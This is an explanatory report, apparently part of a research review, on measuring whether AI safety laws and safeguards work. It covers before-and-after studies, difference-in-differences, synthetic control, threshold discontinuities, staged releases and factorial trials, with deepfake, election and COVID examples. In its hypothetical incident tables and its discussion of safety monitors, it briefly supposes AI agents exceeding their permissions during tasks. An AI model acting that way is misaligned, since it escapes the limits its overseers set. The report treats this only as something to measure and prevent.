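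The Cruise result is much better evidence than the TikTok result. The number of collisions was steady beforehand and fell almost to zero as soon as the cars were parked, which obviously explains the fall. It is very unlikely that something else stopped the collisions in the same month.

But the fall shows the effect of taking the cars off the road, so a regulator can learn little from it about how to make them safer. Suppose the cars had been driving 350,000 miles a month with seven collisions, or 20 per million miles. After the suspension they drove no miles, so there is no new rate to compare with the old one. Some of Cruise's passengers presumably travelled in other cars instead, and collisions involving only ordinary cars do not appear in the state's autonomous vehicle reports. The total number of road collisions may therefore have fallen by less than six to eight a month, or not at all.

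The same problem arises when an AI developer withdraws a product after an incident and adds a filter or monitor before relaunching it. The withdrawal itself will reduce incidents, so the fall doesn't show whether the filter or monitor works. Only the number of incidents per use after the relaunch can show that.

### Does internal monitoring improve compliance?

Researchers can also compare incidents instead of periods. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database. They used automated text analysis to look for evidence that the organisation involved had followed nine provisions, including Article 72 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release.

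Organisations detected only 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. Of these, 87.5% showed full or partial compliance with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the 456 incidents discovered by journalists, users or other outsiders. Mumtaz and colleagues suggest that monitoring may be the most effective improvement available, but caution that the association may not be causal.

Differences in how well organisations are run could explain part of the gap. Suppose monitoring has no effect on compliance, but well-run organisations leave evidence of compliance in 90% of their incidents and other organisations in 5%. If well-run organisations account for 95% of the internally detected incidents and 1% of the other incidents, the two compliance rates will be 86% and 6%, close to the observed ones. Organisational quality alone probably does not account for the whole gap, because the differences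 would have to be this extreme.

The definition of compliance probably accounts for much of the remaining difference between the groups. The researchers judged compliance with Article 72 partly by how the incident was detected. An organisation that finds a problem through its own monitoring has supplied evidence that it monitors its system, so the comparison is partly circular. Compliance with the American NIST framework, a set of voluntary guidelines for managing AI risk, differed much less between the groups, at 95.8% and 58.1%, but that measure also includes evidence of monitoring.

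The sample is also limited to incidents that became public, so it omits faults that a company's monitor caught early and the company repaired quietly. The study does not measure how often monitored and unmonitored systems cause harm, so it cannot show whether monitoring prevents incidents. It shows only that organisations which discovered their own incidents left more evidence of following the rules. In many cases the study applies those rules retrospectively, because the EU did not adopt the AI Act until June 2024.

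### How to make these studies more convincing

Longer records would help, but the length needed depends on how often incidents occur. Suppose a policy halves the number of incidents, and incidents occur independently. At a starting rate of 0.3 incidents a month, an analyst would need about 13 years of data on each side of the policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At 6.7 a month, about seven months on each side would be enough.

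Longer windows also contain more policies. A window of seven months on either side of the Bletchley Declaration would include ten of the other 21 events in the deepfake study. Extending the window to reduce the influence of chance therefore often increases the influence of other policies. Weekly or daily counts of a more common outcome, such as blocked requests, can provide more data without a longer window.

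Analysts can also test *placebo dates*, on which no policy began. The deepfake series has 103 months, so there are 98 possible dates with three months on each side. If a tenth of the dates without a policy show a fall as large as the one after TikTok's policy, the TikTok result is unremarkable. This test uses the variation in the data, so it does not assume a bell curve.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, used several of these improvements. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, a major website for sexual deepfakes, shut down. They collected 48 weeks of posts from three other websites. To estimate what would have happened without the vote and the shutdown, they used a weighted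 average of sections on each site that did not focus on deepfakes. This average had closely matched the deepfake section before the vote.

Deepfake activity rose after the law. One site, which the researchers call Website A, had 737 more deepfake posts a week than the comparison predicted. The researchers repeated the analysis for each of the site's other sections, as if the law had targeted that section, and none showed as large a change as the deepfake section. On the anonymous forum 4chan, a section used mainly to request deepfakes had about 3,300 more posts a week than predicted.

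Some users probably moved from MrDeepfakes to Website A. But MrDeepfakes averaged only about 130 posts a week over its seven years, so unless it was far busier by the end, migration cannot explain the whole increase. The comparison with ordinary pornography does not rule out better image generators as a cause, because they would increase only deepfakes. On a third site, posts tagged "AI-generated" rose by 103 a week more than predicted, but those tagged "Fakes", which are altered to look like someone else, did not rise significantly. This would fit a general growth in AI images, although the site's users apply the tags inconsistently.

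The dates also overlap with other events. Activity on Website A began to exceed the prediction in March, near a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, and 4chan was offline for 11 days shortly before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the vote and the shutdown as one "compound intervention" and acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of each. Their study is good evidence that the two together did not quickly suppress deepfakes on these sites. It cannot show whether the Act alone reduced them, because the shutdown may have sent enough new users to the other sites to hide a reduction.

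Comparing the deepfakes with an outcome that better software would affect but the law could not, such as sexual AI images of invented people, might resolve part of this. If those images grew as fast as deepfakes of real people, better software would be the likelier explanation for the increase. Faster growth in the deepfakes would suggest that users had arrived from MrDeepfakes.

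## Natural experiments with laws, thresholds and staged releases

Unlike a before-and-after study, which compares outcomes only with the past, a *natural experiment* has a comparison group created by circumstances outside the researcher's control. For example, a law may apply in one state but not in a neighboring one, or a company may introduce a safeguard in one country before another. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference in their outcomes estimates the measure's effect. Researchers have begun to apply such designs to laws about AI content, but for the safeguards and laws that govern the most advanced models, the designs below are still proposals.

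### Comparing states with and without a law

Basu, Meghani and Siddiqi (2017), in *Evaluating the Health Impact of Large-Scale Public Policy Changes*, explain difference-in-differences with California's anti-smoking law of 1988, using Colorado as the comparison. If A₁ and A₂ are California's smoking rates before and after the law, and B₁ and B₂ are Colorado's, then

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁).

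Suppose state A bans sexual deepfakes of real people, and reports of them rise from 50 to 60 per million residents over the next year. In state B, which has no such law, they rise from 40 to 56. The law's estimated effect is (60 − 50) − (56 − 40) = −6, or 6 fewer reports per million. A before-and-after study of state A would have shown only that reports rose by 10.

The estimate assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that reports in state A would also have risen by 16 without the law. Basu and colleagues treat a comparison state as valid if its earlier trend did not differ significantly. Stone, Schuler and colleagues (2025) caution in *Choosing an analytic approach* that similar earlier trends are only suggestive, because nobody can observe what would have happened after the law took effect if it had not been passed. This caution is justified, since reports in two states can follow the same trend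 for years and then diverge when a new image generator becomes popular in one of them first.

If, in the same month, state A also began requiring platforms to remove such images within two days, the −6 is the combined effect of both laws. A third state might help separate them. Suppose state C passed only the removal rule, and its reports rose from 45 to 57. Comparing C with B gives 12 − 16 = −4 for the removal rule. Comparing A with C gives 10 − 12 = −2 for the ban when the removal rule is also in place. This assumes that the removal rule works equally well in A and C. Otherwise, the estimate for the ban includes some of the removal rule's effect.

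States usually pass similar laws at different times, which researchers call *staggered adoption*. This makes it less likely that one unusual month explains every estimate. But states that adopted early make poor comparisons for later ones if the law's effect is still growing. Suppose a law prevents 5 reports per million in its first year and 10 in its second, and state C adopts it when state A is in its second year. That year, the law lowers reports by 5 per million in C and by another 5 in A, so comparing the changes in the two states suggests that the law does nothing in C. Researchers avoid this by comparing each adopter only with states that have no such law at the time.

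Few states remain without a deepfake law. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counted 64 deepfake laws adopted by state lawmakers in 2025 by 10 July, compared with 52 by the same date in 2024. Michigan then became the 48th state with one, 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now* reports. More states lack a law on political deepfakes. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States* counted 28 states with such laws in January 2026, which leaves 22 without.

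The laws also differ in what they do. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps one federal and 63 state laws on AI-generated intimate images to the technologies each targets. Arkansas, for example, lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards. An analyst who codes this law and a law against people who post such images as the same measure will estimate their average effect rather than the effect of either one.

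Federal action also makes the effects of state laws harder to isolate. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours but leaves the state laws in force (WashU Law, *Explicit Images*). Difference-in-differences removes the Act's effect only if that effect is the same in every state. In December 2025, an executive order also made some federal funds depend on states' AI laws, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A state that fears losing money may enforce its law weakly, so the law's effective date may be a poor guide to when anything changed.

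### What happened after states regulated AI in elections

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) applied the design to state AI laws. The study used detection software to score how much of each campaign's material came from AI, drawing on websites, emails and posts on X from 12,977 candidates for American office between 2023 and 2025. Since 2019, twenty-six states had passed laws that prohibited deceptive AI content in elections or required campaigns to label it.

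In a regression that only loosely controlled for differences between states, candidates under a prohibition used about 15% more AI content than candidates in states without a law. States where campaigns already use a lot of AI may be more likely to pass prohibitions, which could explain the difference even if the laws didn't increase AI use. The researchers then used the form of difference-in-differences described above, comparing candidates before and after their own state's law and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. The difference almost vanished, to −0.018 on a transformed scale (95% interval −0.059 to 0.023).

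Candidates for federal office used less AI content under a law, by 0.035 (interval 0.005 to 0.064). The estimated reduction for state offices was 0.026, with an interval that included zero. These estimates are too close to give good reason to think the laws affected federal candidates more than state ones. The federal result is also one of several comparisons, and Gueorguieva and colleagues say it is not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

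A null result is hard to interpret because the study measured all detectable AI content, including harmless website text. The laws mostly cover "materially deceptive" content, and most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. If 2% of AI content were deceptive and a law eliminated all of it, the total would fall by only 2%. A count of deceptive advertisements would test the laws better, though someone would have to judge which advertisements are deceptive.

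### Users who cross the border without moving

Adult websites provide the most informative precedent for restricting chatbots by state. Since 2023, 25 American states have required these sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest, responded by blocking all visitors from most of these states, while its two main rivals ignored the laws. In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) studied the result using browsing records from about 550,000 people. They used a *stacked* design, which makes a separate comparison for each state's change and then combines the comparisons, so that states with older restrictions are not used as the comparison group.

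Of every 100 hours people had spent on the leading sites, 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Another 30 continued on the blocked sites through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location. Ten moved to sites that ignored the law, and only 10 disappeared.

The researchers could see the VPN traffic because their data recorded where each panel member lived. If they had located visitors by internet address, as many sources of web data do, the 30 VPN hours would have appeared to come from outside the state, and the estimated fall would have been 40% instead of 10%. The error would have been larger still if those hours had been counted in comparison states.

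The panel contained only adults, so the study does not measure the effect on the minors the laws were meant to protect. It is still good evidence that a state-by-state restriction can look far more effective than it is. If a state barred minors from companion chatbots, a fall in the recorded number of local users would not be enough to show that the law had worked. Researchers would need an outcome tied to where people live, such as a survey of teenagers or visits to local hospitals.

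### One model for the whole world

Spillover occurs when a measure in one place changes the outcome in another. With AI, a developer can cause it by selling the same model everywhere.

Suppose a developer responds to California's SB 53 with a safeguard that cuts incidents from 100 to 80 per million sessions and installs it for every customer. Incidents fall by 20 in California and by 20 in Texas. Difference-in-differences gives an estimated effect of 0, although the law prevented a fifth of incidents in both states. If the developer instead installed a weaker version outside California and incidents there fell by 10, the estimate would be 10, half the true effect in California.

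Basu and colleagues describe studies that tested for spillover by checking whether the outcome changed suddenly among people the policy did not cover. This check is hard to use here because a sudden fall in the outcome in Texas in January 2026 could be spillover from California or the result of a new model unrelated to the law.

The design therefore suits rules whose effects stay in one place. A rule on election advertisements, for example, mainly changes what one state's campaigns publish, whereas a duty to protect a model's weights or test it before release changes the product that everybody uses. Rules on who may use a chatbot fall in between, because a company can apply them state by state but may find a single national policy cheaper.

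Minnesota is a promising case. On 1 August 2026, it became the first state to ban online services from offering tools that generate fake nude images of real people, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology*. If services respond by blocking only Minnesotans, researchers can estimate the law's effect by comparing the state with others. If services close for everyone, the law will have had a larger effect, but a comparison between states will not detect it.

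### Building a comparison from several places

When only one place adopts a measure, there may be no other place similar enough to compare it with. *Synthetic control* compares it with a weighted average of several places that did not adopt the measure, called donors. The weights, which are usually positive and add up to one, are chosen so that the average matches the adopter's record before the measure. The estimated effect is the difference between the adopter and this average afterwards.

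For example, suppose that before the ban, searches for these image tools rose from 30 to 36 per 100,000 residents in Minnesota, from 20 to 30 in Wisconsin and from 40 to 42 in Iowa. The average of Wisconsin and Iowa matches Minnesota at both points, though neither state does alone. After the ban, searches were at 34 in Wisconsin and 50 in Iowa, for an average of 42, but at 33 in Minnesota. The ban therefore prevented an estimated 9 searches per 100,000 residents. With only two earlier figures for each state, the match could easily be a coincidence, so a real study would need dozens. It should also exclude Texas and California, because both have passed laws against operators of such tools.

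Researchers have used synthetic control to study online rules. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, hosts a study of a state age-verification law in which the researchers registered their plan in advance, measured Google searches, and used states without such a law as donors. Brown and colleagues warn that Google's data locate users by internet address, so some searches made through VPNs may be counted in the donor states.

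Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's deepfake study, which used the other sections of each website as donors, shows how having few donors limits what a researcher can conclude. Their significance test ranked the change in the deepfake section against the change in each donor. With *J* donors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*J* + 1). The deepfake section of Website A ranked first of 27 sections, which gives a p-value of 0.037. The 4chan test had only ten sections, so its p-value could not be lower than 0.1. They mark both results as significant, the second because it reached the minimum, but a result that chance alone would produce one time in ten is weak evidence.

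The result did not depend much on the exact start date. When they moved the start back six weeks, to the British compliance deadline, the estimated increase on Website A changed only from 737 to 763 posts a week.

There are far fewer donors among frontier developers. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and a researcher could try to build a synthetic Meta from five signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon) to estimate what would have happened if it had signed. With six developers in total, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/6, or 0.17. Every new model from a donor would disturb the match. And if Meta had more incidents per session than all five, no average of them could reach its level. Stone and colleagues describe an extension that can improve the fit by allowing negative weights, but it extrapolates beyond the developers in the data, so a close match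 would no longer mean that similar developers existed.

### Legal thresholds

Regression discontinuity compares cases just above a threshold with cases just below it. A model trained with 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations should be much like one trained with 0.95 × 10²⁵, but EU law places extra duties only on the larger one. If incidents drop sharply at the threshold while everything else changes smoothly, the duties probably caused the drop. The estimate is for models near the threshold and may not hold for much larger ones.

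Srivastava and Sah propose using the design for AI regulation, but nobody could yet carry it out convincingly with the thresholds for advanced models, partly because too few models would fall just above them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. If there were 200, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, only about ten would be within 25% above the threshold. If the study measured serious incidents, most of those ten models would probably have none.

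Developers can also choose which side of a threshold to be on. A company that wants to avoid SB 53's duties could stop training at 0.99 × 10²⁶ operations, just under the law's threshold. Companies that do this may care less about safety or may only want to avoid paperwork, but either way they differ from those that cross the threshold. Researchers normally check for this by looking for an unusual cluster of cases just below the threshold, but with only a handful of models, they couldn't distinguish a cluster from chance.

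A developer may give up little by staying below the threshold. In December 2026, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, credits rapid progress in algorithms. A company could therefore avoid the law and still release a leading model, though this does not show that Anthropic was trying to avoid it.

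The disclosure also showed that outsiders' estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov recalled guessing that Anthropic used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the initial training of its Opus 4 models. He then revised his assumptions to fit a figure a quarter of that, which moved the models from above California's threshold to below it.

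Such errors matter most near a threshold. Suppose the duties prevent 20 incidents per million sessions, but analysts put a quarter of the models on each side in the wrong group. Then 75% of the models they place above the line are regulated, as are 25% of those they place below it, so the measured difference is only 10 incidents per million sessions. Developers are also less likely to document smaller models publicly, as Epoch AI notes, so a lack of recorded incidents below the line could reflect missing records.

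*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that crossing a threshold should trigger several kinds of scrutiny, such as notifying the regulator, evaluating the model and assessing its risks. If these all begin at the same threshold, a sharp change there would show only their combined effect, even with better measurement. There may also be no sharp change, because a company with models on both sides of the threshold will probably apply the same safety framework to both.

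SB 53's revenue threshold avoids some of these problems. Revenue is easier to audit than compute, and few companies would turn away customers to avoid publishing a safety framework. But comparing developers just above and below the threshold requires several that have trained a frontier model and earn close to $500 million a year, and the best-known frontier developers earn far more. A company that grows from $400 million to $600 million in a year also gains customers, staff and products, so comparing it with its own past would mix the law's effect with the effects of growth.

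Changing a threshold could be more informative. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that lawmakers regulate large developers' models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). If California lowered its threshold, models between the old and new thresholds would become regulated on a known date, while smaller models would stay unregulated and larger ones would stay regulated. Researchers could then compare these groups using difference-in-differences. They would still need the true compute figures, which most developers keep secret for competitive reasons.

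### Thresholds with thousands of cases on each side

Other thresholds are much better suited to this design. Srivastava and Sah suggest rules that require a person to review an AI system's decision when a transaction is large or a risk score is high. Suppose a bank requires review of every AI-approved payment above $10,000, and 30 in 10,000 payments just below the limit cause a loss, compared with 18 in 10,000 just above it. Review then seems to prevent 12 losses per 10,000 payments of about that size. The bank would have thousands of such payments and know their exact amounts, but it would need to exclude customers who split a payment to stay under the limit.

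The same paper suggests that the EU AI Act's category of high-risk systems also creates a discontinuity. This is less convincing because the Act assigns systems to the category mainly by purpose. There is no scale on which a tool that ranks job applicants falls just above one that recommends films, so there are no near-identical cases to compare.

If a chatbot applies stricter rules to users under 18, its developer could also compare conversations in the months before and after users' eighteenth birthdays. Users cannot choose when they turn 18, but they can lie about their age, so the comparison should include only those who have verified it. It would estimate the combined effect of the stricter rules, since they all end on the same day.

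### Staged releases

A developer can create useful comparisons by introducing measures in stages. Suppose it operates in three similar regions and plans to add the filter and the identity check from the earlier examples. It starts with the filter in one region and the identity check in another, and delays both in the third. The figures are incidents per 100,000 sessions.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
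|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 40 (neither) | 28 (filter) | 24 (both) |
| Region B | 40 (neither) | 30 (check) | 24 (both) |
| Region C | 40 (neither) | 40 (neither) | 40 (neither) |

The developer now has all four rates needed to calculate each measure's effect, whether that measure is introduced first or second. Region C shows whether incidents would have changed anyway. If its rate had fallen to 36 in the second quarter, the developer would subtract that fall of 4 from the changes in the other two regions.

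This proposal relies on the regions being alike, but developers usually choose the rollout order for a reason. They might start where incidents are most common, where a regulator is most insistent, or where a failed launch would do the least damage. If region A gets the filter first because of a sudden wave of attacks, incidents there would probably have fallen anyway. Assigning the order at random would remove this problem.

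Users can also get around a staged release by moving between regions, as the VPN users did. Those who move from region A to region C make the filter look more effective than it is, as do attackers who switch to a competitor. A developer can reduce this error by assigning each account to its billing region rather than the region its sessions appear to come from.

If a developer releases a measure to only one age group, it can compare age groups within a single country. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), an evaluation of 18 chatbots, tested a prompt based on OpenAI's Under-18 Principles. The prompt instructs chatbots to avoid romantic roleplay and emotional dependence with users aged 13 to 17. A developer that introduced such a rule only for users under 18 could compare the change in incidents among them with the change among adults. The best comparison group is 18- and 19-year-olds, because their chatbot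 use is the most similar to that of younger teenagers.

The rule would miss some of the teenagers it was meant to protect. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' descriptions of companion chatbots, includes one from a user who said a chatbot continued to use sexual language after they told it they were underage. Suppose a safeguard prevents 40% of incidents on the accounts it covers, but a quarter of teenagers use accounts that list an adult age. If incidents are equally common on both kinds of account, the safeguard would reduce incidents among all teenagers by only 30%. The 40% figure helps an engineer judge whether the safeguard works, and the 30% figure helps a lawmaker judge how much the rule protects teenagers overall.

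The same study describes a teenager who lost access to an app that had helped with their mental health. A strict rule may therefore reduce recorded incidents partly by sending young people to other chatbots, so a developer should report incidents both per conversation and per user.

A company can also stage a release by product. It could add a monitor to its coding agent in March and to its browsing agent in June, which leaves three months in which only the coding agent has it. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can enforce the Act's duties against new models a year before it can enforce them against older ones. One company may have both kinds of model during that year, but they will differ in capability, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of enforcement unless the company also keeps its older models' safeguards unchanged.

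### Separating measures by the type of harm

If measures start everywhere on the same day, it may still be possible to separate their effects by looking at which kinds of incident change. Basu and colleagues describe a similar idea in a study of Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The researchers compared deaths in states that expanded the programme with deaths elsewhere, and used people aged 65 and over, whom the expansion did not cover, to remove the effects of other changes in each state.

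For AI safeguards, this is a proposal. Suppose a developer adds the filter, the identity check and the monitor on the same day, without changing the model. The filter checks every request. The identity check applies only to users who want sensitive functions, such as tools for finding flaws in software. The monitor checks for agents that exceed their permissions while doing harmless tasks for honest customers. Neither of the other measures would stop these customers. None of the three should affect how often the model makes up quotations. The counts are hypothetical and cover one quarter before the change and one after.

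| Type of incident | Measures that can affect it | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers in ordinary chat | Filter | 400 | 308 | 0.77 |
| Misuse of sensitive functions | Filter and identity check | 250 | 154 | 0.616 |
| Agents exceeding their permissions | Monitor | 200 | 132 | 0.66 |
| Invented quotations | None | 500 | 550 | 1.10 |

Invented quotations rose by 10%, perhaps because usage grew. If the other types would have risen by the same proportion, dividing their ratios by 1.10 removes that growth and leaves 0.70 for dangerous answers, 0.56 for sensitive functions and 0.60 for the agents' incidents. On that assumption, the filter prevented 30% of dangerous answers, and the monitor prevented 40% of the agents' incidents. For sensitive functions, the filter alone would have left 0.70 of the incidents, and the filter and check together left 0.56. Since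 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80, the check prevented 20% of the incidents that got past the filter.

Chance still matters with counts of this size. If incidents occur independently, the 95% interval runs from a 15% to a 42% reduction for the filter, from a 23% to a 53% reduction for the monitor, and from a 38% reduction to a 3% increase for the check. The check is the hardest to measure because its estimate depends on the filter's.

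The method requires each measure to affect only the types listed beside it, and it fails if two measures affect exactly the same types. If the developer had also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, both the filter and the training would have reduced the first two types, and the pattern would not have shown how much each contributed.

It also requires the filter to work equally well on ordinary chat and sensitive functions. If the filter actually stops 40% of misuse of sensitive functions, it leaves 0.60 of those incidents, and the check has reduced that only to 0.56, a further drop of 7%. An engineer could test this by running old requests of both kinds through the filter.

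Changes in reporting can cause a larger error, because a monitor also uncovers incidents. A monitor that prevents 40% of agents' incidents would seem to prevent only 10% if it also increased by half the share of incidents that the developer detects. The developer could avoid this error by counting only incidents that customers reported, provided that customers did not change how often they complain.

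The calculation has already used invented quotations to estimate growth, so the developer needs another unaffected type, such as arithmetic errors, to check the assumption of common growth. If arithmetic errors also rose by about 10%, the assumption is more credible. If they fell by 20%, something else changed, and the estimates for the three measures are unreliable. Such a change is likely when the developer releases a new model with the safeguards, since the model may make fewer factual errors while its agents take on riskier tasks.

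The method might separate the effects of the two sets of EU rules that began to apply on 2 August 2026. The rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI should reduce complaints from people who thought they were talking to a person. The Commission's new enforcement powers over general-purpose models should have little effect on those complaints but might reduce security failures. A researcher would need records of both complaints and security failures that start before August and use the same categories throughout. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that New York's law does not require public disclosure, so the mandatory reports under that law will not provide these records.

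The table compares the designs as of December 2026.

| Design | Status | Main assumptions | Data needed | Feasibility now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences between states | Carried out for election content and age verification | Parallel trends; no spillover; no second law at the same time | Outcomes by place of residence for several periods; dates and contents of laws | Good for laws with local effects; poor for SB 53 |
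| Synthetic control | Carried out for deepfake forums and age verification | The weighted donors would have kept matching; the measure does not affect them | A long record before the measure; many donors | Possible for Minnesota's ban; poor for frontier developers |
| Discontinuity at a compute or revenue threshold | Proposal | Nobody chooses a side; nothing else changes at the line | True compute or revenue; incidents for each model; many cases near the line | Very poor |
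| Discontinuity at a review limit or an age | Proposal | As above | A company's own records of amounts or verified ages | Good for companies with large numbers of users or transactions |
| Staged release without random assignment | Proposal | Regions, groups or products would have changed alike; users do not switch | Usage and incidents for each stage; exact start dates | Good for developers; poor for outsiders |
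| Separation by type of harm | Proposal | Each measure affects only the listed types; growth and reporting change equally | Incidents sorted by type in the same way before and after | Fair with a developer's logs; poor with public databases |

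## Randomised experiments

If a developer tosses a coin for each account and switches the filter on for heads, attackers and heavy users are each as likely to get the filter as not. The groups can still differ by chance, but these differences tend to shrink as the number of accounts grows, and a confidence interval allows for them. Random assignment therefore removes confounding, even by factors nobody has thought of.

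If one coin toss switches on both the filter and the identity check, the two remain collinear and the experiment measures only their combined effect. Tossing a separate coin for the identity check fills all four cells of the earlier table. This is the simplest factorial experiment. *MCMTC*, a guide to designing experiments on digital health programmes, describes one with 400 people and two components, which puts about 100 people in each cell. Each component's effect is estimated from all 400 people, by comparing the 200 who receive it with the 200 who do not. Two separate trials would need 800 people in total for the same precision.

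Suppose the developer records 2.5 million sessions in each cell, at the earlier rates of 40, 28, 30 and 24 incidents per 100,000. If incidents occur independently, the filter prevents an average of 9 incidents per 100,000 sessions (95% interval 6.8 to 11.2) and the check prevents 7 (4.8 to 9.2). The filter prevents 12 without the check and 6 with it, a difference of 6 (1.7 to 10.3). Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. Halving the width of the interval for this difference would take four times as many sessions.

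### Testing many measures with fewer combinations

Eight measures have 256 combinations. A *fractional factorial* experiment assigns only some of them, chosen so that no measure is correlated with any other. The cost is *aliasing*, which means that the estimate for one effect also contains another. For example, a developer could test three measures with four of the eight possible combinations:

| Filter | Identity check | Monitor | Incidents per 100,000 sessions |
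|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Off | 28 |
| Off | On | Off | 30 |
| Off | Off | On | 40 |
| On | On | On | 24 |

The monitor has no effect in this example, but incidents average 32 with it and 29 without it, so it appears to cause three incidents. The monitor is on exactly when the filter and the check are both on or both off, so the estimate of its effect includes half of the overlap between their effects. More sessions would not remove this error.

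Larger designs can confine aliasing to effects that are probably small. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features* tested six changes to the reports that tell clinicians how well they meet a standard. It used 32 of the 64 possible combinations, so the estimated effect of each change was mixed only with the interaction among the other five. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* is a protocol for a trial of five components, using 16 of the 32 possible combinations. In that design, the estimated interaction between any two components is mixed with the interaction among the other three. The researchers accepted this because their theory predicted no sizeable interactions among three or more components.

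Eight AI safeguards can be switched on or off in 256 combinations. A standard design that tests 64 of these can estimate the interaction between each pair of safeguards separately, if interactions among three or more are negligible. A design that tests 16 can estimate the 28 pairwise interactions only as seven combined groups of four, which is risky when safeguards are likely to overlap. A developer with millions of accounts may not need to test only a subset, because software can assign accounts to all 256 combinations. Subsets are more useful when the developer has to randomise whole regions or companies, since there will be too few to cover every combination.

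### What trials of COVID-19 measures achieved

By August 2021, researchers had registered more than 4,000 randomised trials on COVID-19. *Randomized trials on non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19* (Hirt, Janiaud and Hemkens, 2022) found that only 41 of them tested non-pharmaceutical interventions, and that nine of those 41 had published results by November. More than 300 trials included the drug hydroxychloroquine. *Non-pharmaceutical interventions to reduce COVID-19 transmission in the UK* (Duval, Evans and colleagues, 2024) found 151 UK studies of individual measures outside health and social care. Of these, 100 were modelling studies and two were randomised trials.

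Walport (2023), in *Executive Summary to the Royal Society report*, describes three obstacles to randomised trials of social measures. Governments had to act before anyone could design a trial, they applied measures nationally and in combination, and researchers had ready-made protocols for drugs but not for these measures. The size of the trials needed was another obstacle. Hirt and colleagues cite an estimate that a trial of school closures in Norway would have needed about 1,000 schools when infections were low, but they point out that France, Germany and the United Kingdom have more than 80,000 primary schools between them.

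The largest trial of masks covered 600 Bangladeshi villages. In *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022) paired similar villages and chose one of each pair at random to receive eight weeks of free masks, information, reminders in public places and encouragement from local leaders. They randomised villages because masks may also protect people who do not wear them, an effect that a comparison of individuals would miss. Mask use was 13.3% in the control villages and 42.3% in the treated villages. The share of adults with both symptoms and antibodies was 0.76% in the control villages and 0.68% in the treated villages, an adjusted ratio of 0.91 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.00).

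That ratio measures the combined effect of a bundle of measures. People in the treated villages also kept their distance from others more often (29.2% against 24.1%), so masks may not account for all of the reduction. Abaluck and colleagues tried to separate the effects of different ways of promoting masks by randomising several additional measures among the treated villages or households. Text messages, payments to village leaders and public pledges had no detectable effect on mask use, although most of the policymakers and health experts they had polled expected text messages and incentives to work.

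In-person reminders seemed to matter most, accounting for 19 of the 29 percentage points, but the team did not randomise them. The estimate comes from comparing an early pilot without reminders with a later pilot and the main trial, so it has the weaknesses of any before-and-after study. Even in a large experiment, randomisation supports only comparisons between groups that were assigned at random.

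The main result is also less secure than the size of the trial suggests. Chikina, Pegden and Recht (2022), in *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial*, counted 1,106 cases among the 156,938 people enrolled in the control villages and 1,086 among the 170,497 enrolled in the treated ones. The rates differ mainly because staff had enrolled more people in the treated villages. The staff who asked for consent knew which villages would receive masks, and they recorded more households as absent in the control villages.

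This is a serious flaw because enrolment happened after randomisation, so randomisation cannot correct it, but it probably does not explain the whole reduction. If the 13,559 additional people in the treated villages had half the usual rate of infection, removing them would change the ratio from about 0.90 to 0.94. They would need to have had almost no recorded infections for the effect to vanish. However, recorded cases also depended on people reporting symptoms, which a visible campaign could influence. The trial is therefore good evidence that the campaign made people wear masks, but only moderate evidence that it reduced infections.

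*Daily testing for contacts of individuals with SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Young, Eyre and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomised 201 secondary schools and colleges in England. In 99 of them, students and staff who had been in contact with a case stayed at home for ten days. In the other 102, contacts could attend if they tested negative each day. The weekly rate of symptomatic infection was 59.1 per 100,000 people with home isolation and 61.8 with daily testing. After adjustment, the ratio of the daily testing rate to the isolation rate was 0.96 (0.75 to 1.22). The team had decided in advance to accept any increase below 50%, and daily testing met that criterion.

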